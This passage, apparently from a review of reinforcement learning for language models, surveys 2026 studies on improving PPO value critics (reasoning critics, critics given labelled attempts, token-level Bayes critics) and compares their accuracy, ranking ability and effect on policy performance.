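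Other work found similar weaknesses in learned critics. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compared critics with sampled values across several kinds of reasoning and found that PPO's value estimates regularly collapse to a simplistic baseline that gives no useful guidance. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains a model that generates text in blocks, reports that adding a critic lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 90.3% to 80.7%. The paper suggests that the critic's errors were larger than the real differences between actions and so flipped the sign of many advantages, but it did not measure this.

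### Better critics for language models

Three studies from 2026 built better critics and also trained policies with them. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) suspected that a critic that outputs a number in one pass cannot do enough computation. They fitted ordinary critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to the same fixed policy, ten times per size. Larger critics were no more accurate, and results varied sharply between runs. Their alternative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, had lower error at every size, and its error fell as the model grew.

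Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, instead had the critic evaluate each attempt at a problem using other attempts at the same problem, labelled as correct or incorrect. The policy never receives these other attempts, so it works the same way after training. *Le Critique* (2026) gives critics similar extra information, and notes that methods without a critic often do better when the critic fits poorly.

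The information given to the critic mattered more here than its size. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters that saw the extra attempts explained 66% of the variance in returns, while an ordinary critic with 4 billion parameters explained 45%. When Liang and colleagues removed the labels, most of the policy's improvement disappeared.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, focused on local differences. If $V_t$ is the probability of success before token $a_t$, Bayes' rule gives

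$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid \text{failure})},$$

where both probabilities on the right are also conditional on the text so far. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as likely in successful solutions as in failed ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance rises to 75%. Their critic outputs one number per token, adds these numbers up, and converts the sum into a probability.

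The table compares an ordinary critic with the improved one in each study. For Liang and colleagues, the error and ranking figures were measured near the end of a solution, and the final accuracy is for the smaller of two models.

| Study | Accuracy of critic | Ranking | Local differences | Final accuracy of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | squared error 0.067, improved 0.053 | finds the best of eight candidates 20% of the time, improved 33% | not measured | 50.4%, improved 51.9% |
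| Liang and colleagues | squared error 0.15, improved 0.05 | rates a successful attempt above a failed one 78% of the time, improved 94% | correlation with true changes near 0, improved about 0.2 | 43.5%, improved 50.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | lower error at every position | not measured | gets the direction of change right 50.5% of the time, improved 52.7% | 37.5%, improved 45.9% |

The policy improved every time, but so did every property that the studies measured, so they cannot show which property the improvement depended on. The improved critics also require different amounts of computation. Shan and colleagues' method needs about 2.1 times as much computation per training round as PPO for a gain of 1.5 points.

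Ordinary critics added almost nothing. PPO's final score ranged from 1.7 points below GRPO's to 0.2 points above it, across one model size in the first study and two in each of the other two.

Ranking whole attempts is also easier than judging single steps. Liang and colleagues proved that a critic's mean squared error against the outcomes is at least

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\,(1-\Delta)^2,$$

where $R$ is the outcome and $\Delta$ is the critic's average estimate on successful attempts minus its average on failed ones. If half the attempts succeed and the squared error is 0.09, $\Delta$ must be at least 0.4. An accurate critic therefore has to separate successes from failures, but it can do much of this by recognising easy problems. Even the critic with 94% ranking accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true changes from step to step.

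Local differences in the critic's estimates affect how PPO assigns credit. In Wang and colleagues' main setting, a token's advantage is the final outcome minus the critic's estimate just before that token, so the difference between two neighbouring tokens' advantages equals the estimated change in value between them. In one answer, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its true chance of success fell by 0.99. The PPO critic estimated a rise of 0.04, so it ranked the credit for these steps the wrong way round. During training, the PPO critic's accuracy at predicting the direction of such changes fell from 50.3% to 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

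But when both critics learned from the same fixed policy, the new one was right only about two points more often than the ordinary one. That difference alone seems too small to explain an 8.4-point gain in the policy. During joint training the advantage over PPO was larger, 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints.

Some of the gain may come from keeping the estimates between 0 and 1. Estimates in that range can't give a token a negative advantage when the answer is correct, or a positive one when it is wrong. The new critic has this limit built in, unlike an ordinary critic. Wang and colleagues found that the new critic got the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 percentage points more often, and the limit alone might account for much of this. An ordinary critic with the same limit and training loss improved on PPO, though less than the full method. The new critic did much worse than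 the other versions when trained with squared error, so adding up token scores doesn't help by itself.

### Training a critic on rankings or differences

If policies depend on rankings and differences between values, one could train critics on them directly, as Baird and Bertsekas proposed in the 1990s. So far this has not worked well for reasoning steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) fine-tuned language models to find the steps that matter in a solution. One critic learned values and computed each step's advantage by subtracting neighbouring estimates. Adding a loss that trained it to rank the states within a solution had no measurable effect.

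Critics trained directly on step advantages were much worse at picking out the important steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the critic that learned values. One likely reason is that most steps barely change the chance of success, so most advantages are close to zero and noise in the sampled estimates hides the few that are not. Values vary much more, which gives the network more to learn from.

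Better ranking can also come with worse accuracy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracked a critic that predicts success when an attempt's score is above a threshold. Between training steps 200 and 300, the critic got better at ranking attempts, but more than half of its scores moved outside the range from 0 to 1, and the best threshold rose from 0.46 to 1.08. Precision, the share of attempts above the threshold in use that were successful, fell from 0.80 to 0.54. A method that only compares scores would have benefited from the extra training, but one that relies on a threshold has to refit the threshold for the critic it uses.
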